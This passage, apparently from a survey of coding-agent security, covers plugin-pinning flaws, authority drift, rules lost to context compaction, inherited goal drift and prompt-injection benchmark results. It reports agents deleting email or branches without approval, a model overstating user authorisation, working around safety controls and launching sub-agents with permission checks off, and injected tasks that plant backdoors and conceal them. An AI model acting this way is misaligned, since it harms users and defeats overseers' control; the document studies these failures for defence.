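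This case fits the classic flaw only loosely, because the review covered the wrong thing and the files it did cover never changed. Security researchers staged it as a demonstration, and a person who followed the same setup instructions would have run the same content. The agent makes the attack easier mainly by carrying out the whole setup on its own. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. For that to work, the harness would have to run the exact copy it had shown, because an attacker could supply something else if the harness fetched the content again.

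The second disclosure, in September, concerned plugins, which are add-ons that users install from online marketplaces. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and "pin" it by recording its identifier. The agent should then install only that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code without the user clicking on anything, and the installation would still appear to match the pin.

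AIR says that millions of agents were vulnerable, not that they were attacked. The company sells a screening service for plugins, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it argues convincingly that marketplaces could not fully fix the flaw, because the agent's own software fetches the code after the marketplace has finished its review.

The fix is for that software to compare what it received with the pin and stop if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, according to *Plugin4Shell*, a news report on the disclosure (Constantin, 2026).

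Plugin4Shell was an ordinary software fault that didn't depend on a language model misinterpreting its input. That made it much easier to fix than prompt injection, because the harness can check whether an identifier matches without evaluating what the code does. A match shows only that the agent has the version someone reviewed, so the agent will still install any harmful code the reviewer missed.

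### Authority drifts upward

Text can gain authority as an agent passes it along, even if its wording hardly changes. Suppose the user in the failing-test example has told the agent to leave the test file alone, but a comment elsewhere in the repository claims that the maintainers have approved changes to it. The agent first reads the comment as tool output, which has little or no authority. It then writes in its notes that changes to the test file are approved, and the harness labels that note as the agent's own text. If compaction keeps the note and drops the file it came from, nothing left in the context shows that the approval was only a claim in a comment.

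The claim can gain still more authority if the main agent delegates the job to a sub-agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the main agent's assignment takes the place of the user's message inside a sub-agent. Every assignment therefore looks as if the user had authorised it. In the example, the sub-agent would receive a request to change the test file, with no sign that the user had forbidden it.

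A sub-agent with a legitimate assignment may also read hostile text during its work and include the attacker's claim in its report to the main agent. The main agent then receives the claim as a finding from a helper it chose itself. Anthropic has an automated reviewer examine both the assignment and the sub-agent's actions before the report goes back.

Anthropic took this problem into account when it designed auto mode, in which a second model reviews some actions in place of the user. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because the agent might argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. It also removes tool results, since hostile text usually enters through them.

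Withholding text from the reviewer protects it from misleading claims, but also removes some information about where things came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss to better resist injection, because text that let the reviewer trace the name would also expose it to whatever else the text contained.

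An agent can drift beyond what its user authorised even without an attacker. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a repository. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Models that review agents' actions make similar mistakes. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer model had let through and found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

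Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal use and found cases where it worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. These problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even so, an agent's claim that it has permission is poor evidence that the user gave it.

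### Loading guidance at every turn or on demand

A harness can limit what stays in the context by leaving a project's guidance in files for the agent to open when needed, instead of providing it at every turn. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared the two approaches in an ablation study, an experiment that removes or varies one component to see what difference it makes.

Khatri used 17 tasks from three Python projects, based on changes the projects had accepted. Codex attempted all 17 and Claude Code attempted 15. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions: with no guidance, with the full AGENTS.md at every turn, or with a set of reference pages to open on demand. A run passed if its code passed the project's own tests for the change, and the agent had not seen those tests. This produced 288 usable runs.

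| Guidance | Claude Code: runs passed | Codex: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file at every turn | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Neither way of supplying guidance made a detectable difference. Khatri estimates that any effect is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but describes these limits as tentative. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The comparison between the two methods is also imperfect because they gave the agent different material in two of the projects, where the reference pages contained roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md.

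Khatri examined several runs that almost passed. The agents failed because they implemented something incorrectly or chose the wrong design, and general guidance about the project would not have given them what they were missing.

On one project, whose AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, guidance seemed to make Claude Code run the suite less often. It ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with the file supplied at every turn, and 1.67 times with the reference page available on demand. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as exploratory.

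The study measured usefulness, not security, so its results can't show which method is safer. None of the guidance was hostile, and Khatri removed credentials and blocked the agents from changing anything on GitHub. Each method has plausible security advantages. Loading a file at every turn keeps legitimate rules in the model's context, but if an attacker has altered the file, it keeps the attacker's text there too. With on-demand loading, a malicious page affects only sessions in which the agent opens it. The page also arrives as tool output, which models learn to trust less, though that advantage may shrink if the system prompt tells the agent to consult those pages, as it did in Khatri's experiment.

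For general guidance like the files in this study, the results give a team little reason to load everything at every turn, but they do not show that such files are harmless. The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment mostly followed outdated instruction files, so a file can strongly affect how an agent writes code. If the code still passed its tests, Khatri's pass rates would not reveal this influence or a hidden weakness that an attacker had caused the agent to add.

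## How do an agent's rules lose their force during a long session?

In the failing-test example, the agent may edit the test file a hundred steps after the user told it not to, even if nobody has interfered. The rule may still be in the context but influence the model less than before (dilution). Compaction may have dropped the rule (deletion). Or the agent may have been editing test files for some time, and it continues because its context makes that look like the normal way to do the job (inheritance). To find out which happened, researchers have to control what the context contains.

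### Dilution

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each trial was a scripted debugging session about a web application that could not reach its cache. The agent had simulated tools for reading files, running commands and searching logs. In the second turn (a turn is a user message and the agent's full response), the user told the agent to read a policy file with eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

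In the most striking result, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, with no extra material in its context. It included the incident number in every report, so anyone who checked only for that would have thought the agent was still following the policy.

These figures are for one prohibition in one model. Mistral also got worse at avoiding code blocks (from 100% to 53%), but its compliance with the other three prohibitions never fell below 87%. Gamage reports rule-by-rule results for only three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also broke one of the requirements, a closing tag, in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron 120B's results fluctuated without a clear trend, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. So the contrast between prohibitions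 and requirements is real in some models but less consistent than the paper's title suggests.

Gamage proposes that the model attends less to the policy as more text arrives after it. To follow a prohibition, the model has to suppress something it would normally do, every time. Its earlier responses reinforce a requirement, since each one contains the incident number and serves as an example. Responses that correctly omit bullet points don't provide such an example, while any that include them are examples of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate these effects. Outsiders also can't measure attention through the companies' interfaces, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

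The trials came in three versions, which differed only in the tools the model could see. The first had just the three basic tools. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third instead added 20 descriptions of roughly similar length that covered only monitoring data. Gamage ran the third version on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The amount of text accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini and none in Llama, and Gamage attributes the rest to the subject matter of the cloud descriptions. Neither model is among the four with rule-by-rule results. In Mistral, the cloud descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. By turn 25, compliance was 20% with or without them, so the ordinary conversation was enough to lower it that far.

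It's unclear how far this applies to more important rules. Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them reliably, and did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords fades the same way. The rules also reached the model as tool output, which models learn to trust less, so a rule in the system prompt might hold up better. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns, which seems sensible, but did not test this in any of the three versions.

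### Deletion

Compaction can remove a rule altogether. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do afterwards, using nine simulated office and operations tasks. In each task, a rule appears early in the session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work then fills the context, the harness compacts it, and the user asks for something the rule forbids. The model responds with a single tool call, which a program checks but does not run. Each task was repeated three times for every combination of seven models and seven conditions, giving 1,323 episodes.

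With the rule in full view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction undid more than half of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after compaction (16 of 27 episodes, or 59%) than with no rule at all (10 of 27, or 37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the pending request look routine while leaving out the reason to refuse it, though chance may explain some of the difference.

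Chen then had another language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The judged episodes came from five of the models and included some with hostile text meant to influence the summary. The agent violated the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. A simple keyword check gave nearly the same split.

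This correlation could have another cause, so Chen also edited GLM-5.1's context directly. The model never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, which suggests that length alone wasn't responsible. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to 0%.

GLM had seemed immune to compaction in the main test. To find out why, Chen had one model write the summary and another continue from it, with 15 episodes for each pair:

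| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% violations | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM was safe mainly because it wrote better summaries. When it continued from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failures rather than the agent. This slightly overstates the case, because with the same DeepSeek summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model continued. Still, a team that tests its agent only with the rule in view will miss most of this problem.

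Where the rule was stored made a large difference. In a separate test with three models, compaction raised violations by

- 0 percentage points if the rule was in the system message
- 50 points if it was a user instruction
- 45 points if it was a memory entry
- 33 points if it came from a tool's output.

The system message was safe because the harness didn't compact it. Claude Code's main CLAUDE.md is similarly protected, but a rule typed in the chat isn't.

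The type of rule mattered too. Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. The company rules included a $100 spending limit and a requirement to deploy only in one region. The norms prohibited actions such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse such actions without a written rule, so losing the rule changes little. But a model doesn't learn a particular company's spending limit in training, so it needs the written rule. An instruction to leave one test file alone is more like the spending limit, because editing tests is normally acceptable for a coding agent.

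Chen deliberately made the summaries short, so 30% isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Keeping only the most recent messages led to 38% violations, while a method that always kept the oldest message led to none. The effect isn't confined to Chen's own harness. With the summariser from LangMem, a published library for agent memory, violations reached 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM, in 20 runs each. Hostile content in the material an agent reads can also make the agent more likely to lose a rule.

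*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result with a simulated inbox. The study followed up a February 2026 report by Meta's director of AI alignment, whose personal agent had deleted her email although she had told it to confirm first. In the test, the user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

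The summary had lost the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75, a violation rate of 37%, which is almost exactly Chen's figure. But it also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule.

### Repeated compaction

A long session may go through many compactions, and each new summary starts from the previous one. If a summary omits a rule, the rule stays lost unless the harness or the user supplies it again. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

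Other researchers counted how many rules survived. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 real configuration files for coding agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the text in each round. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project decisions, such as never using a certain popular caching program, in a simulated 88-turn conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, and examined every summary the agents wrote. Their percentages below are calculated from the average number of missing rules.

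| Study | Material | Rules kept after one round | Rules kept later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Real configuration files, compressed as text | 53% | 10% after five rounds |
| Zahn and Chana | Simulated conversation | 91% | 62% after two, 46% after three |
| Salle and colleagues | Agents' sessions on a programming benchmark | about 69% | about 36% by the tenth, 20% by the fifteenth |

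Compression lost rules in all of these studies, but at very different rates, which the amount of compression doesn't explain. Zahn and Chana's first round shortened the conversation about ninefold and lost 9% of the rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues only halved their files but lost 47% of them. Perhaps 20 distinct decisions stand out more in a conversation than rules do in a file full of other instructions.

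The 53% and 10% figures need careful interpretation. Zerhoudi and colleagues told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, so the losses are not due to a careless prompt. But before counting the rules, they truncated any summary that exceeded its length limit, which would remove rules near the end. No agent was working during the test either, so the result is better evidence of how badly summaries preserve rules in general than of what happens to a CLAUDE.md, which the harness reloads.

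In Salle and colleagues' runs, too, the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 still left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted often, 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may have produced most of the later summaries, which would make the decline look steeper than it is within a single model.

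### Rules in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues also looked at real work. They took 44 recorded sessions between people and Claude Code, all with at least one compaction, and used a language model to extract the 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand. The next summary kept 81% of them. (A judge from a different model family put it at about 75%.) The losses were very uneven:

- 6% of requirements about what to build
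- 36% of instructions about how to work
- 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

Their explanation is that a summariser records what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without a record of which files are off limits. It can also recover a forgotten feature request from the half-finished code, but an instruction not to touch a file usually exists only in the conversation. This is probably the most useful finding here for people who use coding agents, because it comes from ordinary sessions and applies specifically to the kind of rule that protects other people's work.

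Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses. On average, the summarisers they tested kept 17% of the constraints that the researchers inserted into long conversations. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues, which were paired with the coding-agent runs that resolved them. Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, some of them small. The losses were heaviest in long conversations that the researchers built by joining many shorter chats on similar topics, so rules may survive better in a session about a single coding job. Rules were more likely to survive if they came late in the context, if the user marked them as important, or if they were repeated.

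None of this shows that coding agents broke rules after losing them. In Salle and colleagues' benchmark runs, cheating started before the first compaction, so the missing rules could not have caused it. They suggest that the cheating may even have caused the omission, since an agent in the middle of cheating has little reason to write the rule down. For the recorded sessions, they measured only what the summaries contained. The evidence that agents break rules after losing them comes from Chen's office tasks and the simulated inbox.

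### What else a summary changes

A summary can also add rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that, with the default prompt, about 7% of one model's summaries and 4% of another's contained permissions or restrictions that nothing in the history supported. In ten cases, the invented text concerned authorisation. Agents that continued from those summaries almost never took the unauthorised action, but in 40 runs they also never asked for confirmation. Correcting the summary to state the true permission led the agents to ask in 23 of 40 runs, and appending the true permission separately led them to ask in 39. This is authority drift without an attacker, because the approval comes only from the agent's own summary.

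Agents tend to treat their summaries as accurate. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary, and in 22 of those, no output the agent had received supported the entry. Once the original history is gone, the model cannot tell which entries came from output it received and which the summariser added without support.

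An agent can lose its decisions in the same way as its rules. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted. After the harness compacted its full context, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from just before the compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but much less often with the harness's standard summary. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the standard summariser doesn't receive. A method that kept the agent's visible messages word for word and in order, and let it search the old history, roughly doubled how often it kept to its plan compared with the standard summary.

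This was a single case with a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and another model played the user. The case is still informative because nobody had designed it to make the model fail. It also shows that an agent relies on the record of its own earlier behaviour to know what it should be doing, which is usually helpful.

### Inheritance

The same reliance becomes a problem if the earlier behaviour was wrong. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated stock-trading game. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit for a fictional fund. News, market data and messages from stakeholders kept pushing it to reduce emissions instead. Every investment served one aim at the expense of the other, so the researchers could measure drift at step *t* from the portfolio:

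GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the goal in the system prompt, B_other is the money in stocks that work against it, and B_total is the whole budget. The result is 0 if the agent has invested everything according to its goal and 1 if it has done the opposite.

All the newer models stayed at or very near 0 when they played 30 steps from the start. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted. The researchers then took one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and had each of the other models continue it for 10 steps after step 30, with the same system prompt and pressure.

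Several models that had been reliable on their own now continued the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

In a harder version, the system prompt required the agent to minimise emissions for the first 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and ten more before the model being tested took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. The others mostly invested new money correctly but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. The system prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, and the same models had done so in other settings, so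 caution probably doesn't explain the result.

The researchers also changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, using the same model throughout. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, so 15 steps of their own past behaviour influenced them more than the current system prompt. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched to the new goal at once.

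Generally putting the system prompt first does not reliably protect a model from inheriting drift. Menon and colleagues tested for a link by giving models a system prompt and a user message with opposite goals. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, which is consistent with a link. But Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, and it was one of the models that inherited drift most readily.

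None of this involved coding, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The takeover test also started from a single drifting run. Inherited context had a quite different effect in a second simulation, an emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients first, so the size of the effect in a coding session is unknown. However, agents commonly start with a context full of inherited decisions when they resume an old session or take over from a cheaper model.

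### Persona drift appears early

Dilution and inheritance should both make an agent stray further as its session gets longer. *ContextEcho* checks this against 57 donated sessions of real work, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex, with 169 compactions in total. Most of the sessions were software projects, though eight were research or writing.

The researchers copied each session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model typically answers that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but may say Python after a long coding session. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. For comparison, the same model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length.

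Drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the session, and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference (0.03 points on average). Text from an unrelated coding session had about the same effect as the session's own history. So the model's manner seems to change quickly because its context is full of coding work, rather than because it gradually stops following its instructions.

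The size of the effect is uncertain. The average gap was 0.165 points with the main judge, but it had the opposite sign with some judges from four other model families. The ranking of models varied less between judges, and counts of features such as hedging phrases also showed a shift.

ContextEcho mostly measures the manner of an answer, and a coding agent that says it likes Python hasn't broken any rule, so ContextEcho's results are limited evidence against Gamage's. The two sets of results don't really conflict, since Gamage tested specific rules and found a clear decline in only some models. But a short session may not be safe, and compacting the context may not undo the drift. Even in Gamage's trials, with the cloud tools added, Qwen 3.5 already broke the bullet-point rule in 90% of reports at turn 5.

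### Constraint pinning

When compaction removes rules, the harness can put them back, a method Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness copies the rules into a separate buffer that compaction doesn't touch, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. In Chen's tests this added about 47 tokens each time, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

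With pinning, violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions that resembled the forbidden ones, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full context, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. Putting the rule in the system message prevented violations equally well, but a user who states a rule in the chat can't put it there.

Chen reports two main limits. First, the harness can pin a rule only if someone has stated it explicitly enough to quote. Second, violations rose from 0% to 17% when a recent message falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the rule. Labelling the pinned rule as the operator's and saying the conversation could not override it reduced violations only to 10%. Chen believes that a model can't reliably tell a real policy change from a forged one if both reach it as text, and that the operator would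 need a separate channel that nobody can imitate by writing into the context.

Wang and colleagues' inbox test suggests another limit. When they restated the user's rule right after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions but still occurred in 13. One likely reason is that the summary had misstated the task as well as dropping the rule. In the session they describe, it changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email. Restoring the rule didn't correct that description, so the agent had to choose between the two. Chen's tasks were easier because they ended with a fresh request that plainly conflicted with the rule.

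Identifying the rules is also difficult. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any constraints to a running list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, text from a repository or a web page can't get onto the list.

Zerhoudi and colleagues instead sort every line of an agent's stored guidance into types, keeping safety rules and procedures verbatim and shortening the rest. Their system preserved 96% of the rules it had identified over five rounds. If the rules won't fit, it reports a failure instead of silently dropping some. The system's weak point is identifying rules phrased as facts. In a software project, one such rule might be a note that the test database is shared with customers. A standard classifier recognised every rule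 phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as facts. Classifying each sentence by what could go wrong without it raised this to 90%.

All these methods deal with deletion. Pinning a rule might also help it resist dilution, because the harness keeps moving it closer to the end of the context, but Chen didn't test that over long sessions. Pinning offers less protection against inheritance. Menon and colleagues' models had their goal in the system prompt the whole time, and several stated it correctly while failing to act on it. If a rule must hold in every session, it is safer to have the harness enforce it outside the context, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the model remembering it.

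## How often do injected instructions succeed in tests?

The chance that one encounter with hostile text redirects the agent, p, partly determines how far a team can rely on the model itself. Tests published in 2026 found values of p from 0% to more than 90%, and results differ widely even for a single model. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) hid harmful requests in GitHub issues, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried them out in about 74% of runs. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious code in repositories, and about 23% of its attacks succeeded against the same model. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported 13% or 20%, depending on how the runs were scored.

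These results don't contradict each other, because success rates depend on more than the model. The harness determines which tools the model has and how their output reaches it. The permission mode determines whether a harmful command runs immediately, waits for the user or goes to an automated reviewer. Researchers also define success differently. Some count any command that serves the attacker, while others require a planted secret to reach a server or the agent to hide what it did. Success rates also depend on whether the attacker wrote the attack in advance or could revise it after seeing the defence.

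### Rule files and a public competition

An early large test used rule files, which are instruction files for editors such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) introduced AIShellJack, a program that put a poisoned rule file into a project, gave the agent an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands it ran. The researchers wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They used five real projects and ran each test once, with a 180-second limit. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%, according to the team's later summary, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026).

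The set-up favoured the attacker because both editors ran every command without asking and the attacks arrived in a file that agents are supposed to obey. A run counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, so the rates don't measure actual damage. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced, so the 84% rate is now mainly of historical interest.

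*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) reports a public competition that set attackers a harder task. Each of its 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents, had a harmless user request, one place where the participant could insert text, and a specific harmful action that resembled the agent's real work. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might add a backdoor instead. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its closing message gave no sign of it.

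The concealment requirement roughly halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it well enough in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action well enough in only about 24% of such cases, so its 0.5% would be roughly 2% without the requirement. Users may care more about these higher rates, because an attacker who has taken their data has it whether or not the agent mentions it.

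The choice of denominator affects the success rate even more. Participants could try an attack several times and see the agent's response before submitting anything for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The organisers used attempts, which is better for estimating p because participants submitted the attacks that seemed to have worked.

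Attackers succeeded in 2.51% of attempts against coding agents, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through screenshots and 4.82% for other agents with tools. The researchers suggest this may be because their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, resembled the material in models' safety training. The confidence interval for coding, 2.41% to 2.62%, is very narrow because it treats every attempt as independent. But a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, and one template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

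### Requests that look like ordinary work

Singh and colleagues started with six issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests. They varied the harmful request, its location and details such as its language, which gave them 696 malicious issues. They ran each one with six combinations of product and model. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, a summary of the study, counts 2,776 unsafe actions in 4,176 runs, or 66.5%. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a blog post about the paper, breaks the results down by what the issue asked for:

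| Harmful request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install an attacker's package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's own rules, for instance in AGENTS.md | 84.7% |
| Leave behind a script that will run again later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

Requests succeeded more often when they looked like normal development work. Agents routinely install packages, for example, but rarely have a good reason to start thousands of threads. The models' reasons for refusing fit this pattern. Of the 1,400 runs in which the attack failed, 82.9% ended because the model refused the action and only 17.1% because it identified the source as untrustworthy, so distrust of the source stopped the attack in about 6% of all runs.

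The blog post gives success rates of 79.2% for Codex, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code, but its list of which models ran in which product seems to be wrong. The three rates average 66.5% only if Codex ran two models, Cursor three and Claude Code one. In that case, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the same 41.1% rate in Cursor as in Claude Code, and the two GPT models averaged 79.2% in both Codex and Cursor. The 74% for GPT-5.4 comes from the same arithmetic. Success rates therefore varied with the model but not visibly with the product, so Claude Code's lower rate isn't evidence of a safer harness. Singh and colleagues likewise attribute almost all the refusals to the models.

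The percentages are precise, but the test was narrow. All 696 issues were derived from six, and the researchers used a single wording for the user's request. According to the *IssueTrojanBench* blog post, changes such as translating the malicious text into French or moving it within the issue didn't affect the outcome, so the 696 issues provide much less information than 696 unrelated attacks would. The study shows that these agents were easy to misdirect through issues, but a maintainer can't use it to estimate how often a typical malicious issue would succeed.

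### How the user's request changes the outcome

Zhu and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and varied what the user did. They planted malicious code in 20 real repositories, in two versions each, and combined these with four tasks, four styles of wording and three sets of skills or rules. This gave 1,920 runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex, which could carry out every operation without approval. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a simulated server.

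The attack success rate varied widely by task. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when the task was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Running tests was also riskier than setting up the project in smaller experiments with GPT-5.5, with another open-source agent, and with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which resisted the attacks best.

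The agent usually read the malicious file in both riskier tasks, but it seemed to interpret the file differently in each. It warned the user in 30.9% of runs during set-up but in only 8.2% when running tests. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious entry in a configuration file during set-up. When the user asked it to run the tests instead, it treated a malicious test file as part of the test tooling and ran it.

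Much of this is not strictly prompt injection, because the planted material is a program and the agent doesn't have to believe or obey any text in it. The study's figures imply that the attack succeeded in about half of the set-up runs in which the agent never read the malicious file. A developer who ran the same command would have leaked the secret too. So these rates reflect whether agents inspect code before running it more than whether they follow the wrong person's instructions.

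The user's wording had a smaller effect. Zhu and colleagues collected real prompts from social media, grouped them by style and rewrote each task in three of those styles. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with the standard wording, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 49%. Requests with typos raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers chose these three styles because they produced the most distinctive results in a trial on part of the same benchmark, so the effects may be somewhat exaggerated.

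The paper gives two explanations for the effect of short requests. The agent may explore the project more and find the malicious file, or it may do less work and never reach the file. The paper's example supports the second explanation. The agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after a short request, compared with 52 calls and six test commands after the standard one. If that explanation is right, vague prompts aren't safer in any useful sense, because the agent avoids the file only by doing less work.

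Adding explicit security rules made agents warn users more often but didn't reliably reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the malicious code had run, so counting warnings as successful defences would have made the rules look much more effective than they were.

### The same attacks in a different harness

INFUSE, published in October 2026, is the broadest of these tests. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with 56 attacks, from stealing credentials to corrupting a repository's history. They hid the attacks in files, file names, configuration, archives and command output. All 19 models ran in the same simple harness, which let them execute one shell command per step in an isolated environment. The researchers collected 26,220 runs with no defences in place.

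GPT-4o-mini, a language model, read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions. Ordinary software also checked for concrete traces, such as altered credentials. The average success rate across models was 19.6% according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the software, but for some models the software's figure was higher. For GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini's figure was 12.6% and the software's was 19.6%.

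The judge may miss some attacks, so the real average could be higher than the headline figure. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 219 runs and measured how well models' verdicts agreed with those labels, using Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 and tended to overlook compromised runs, while a panel of three models scored 0.92.

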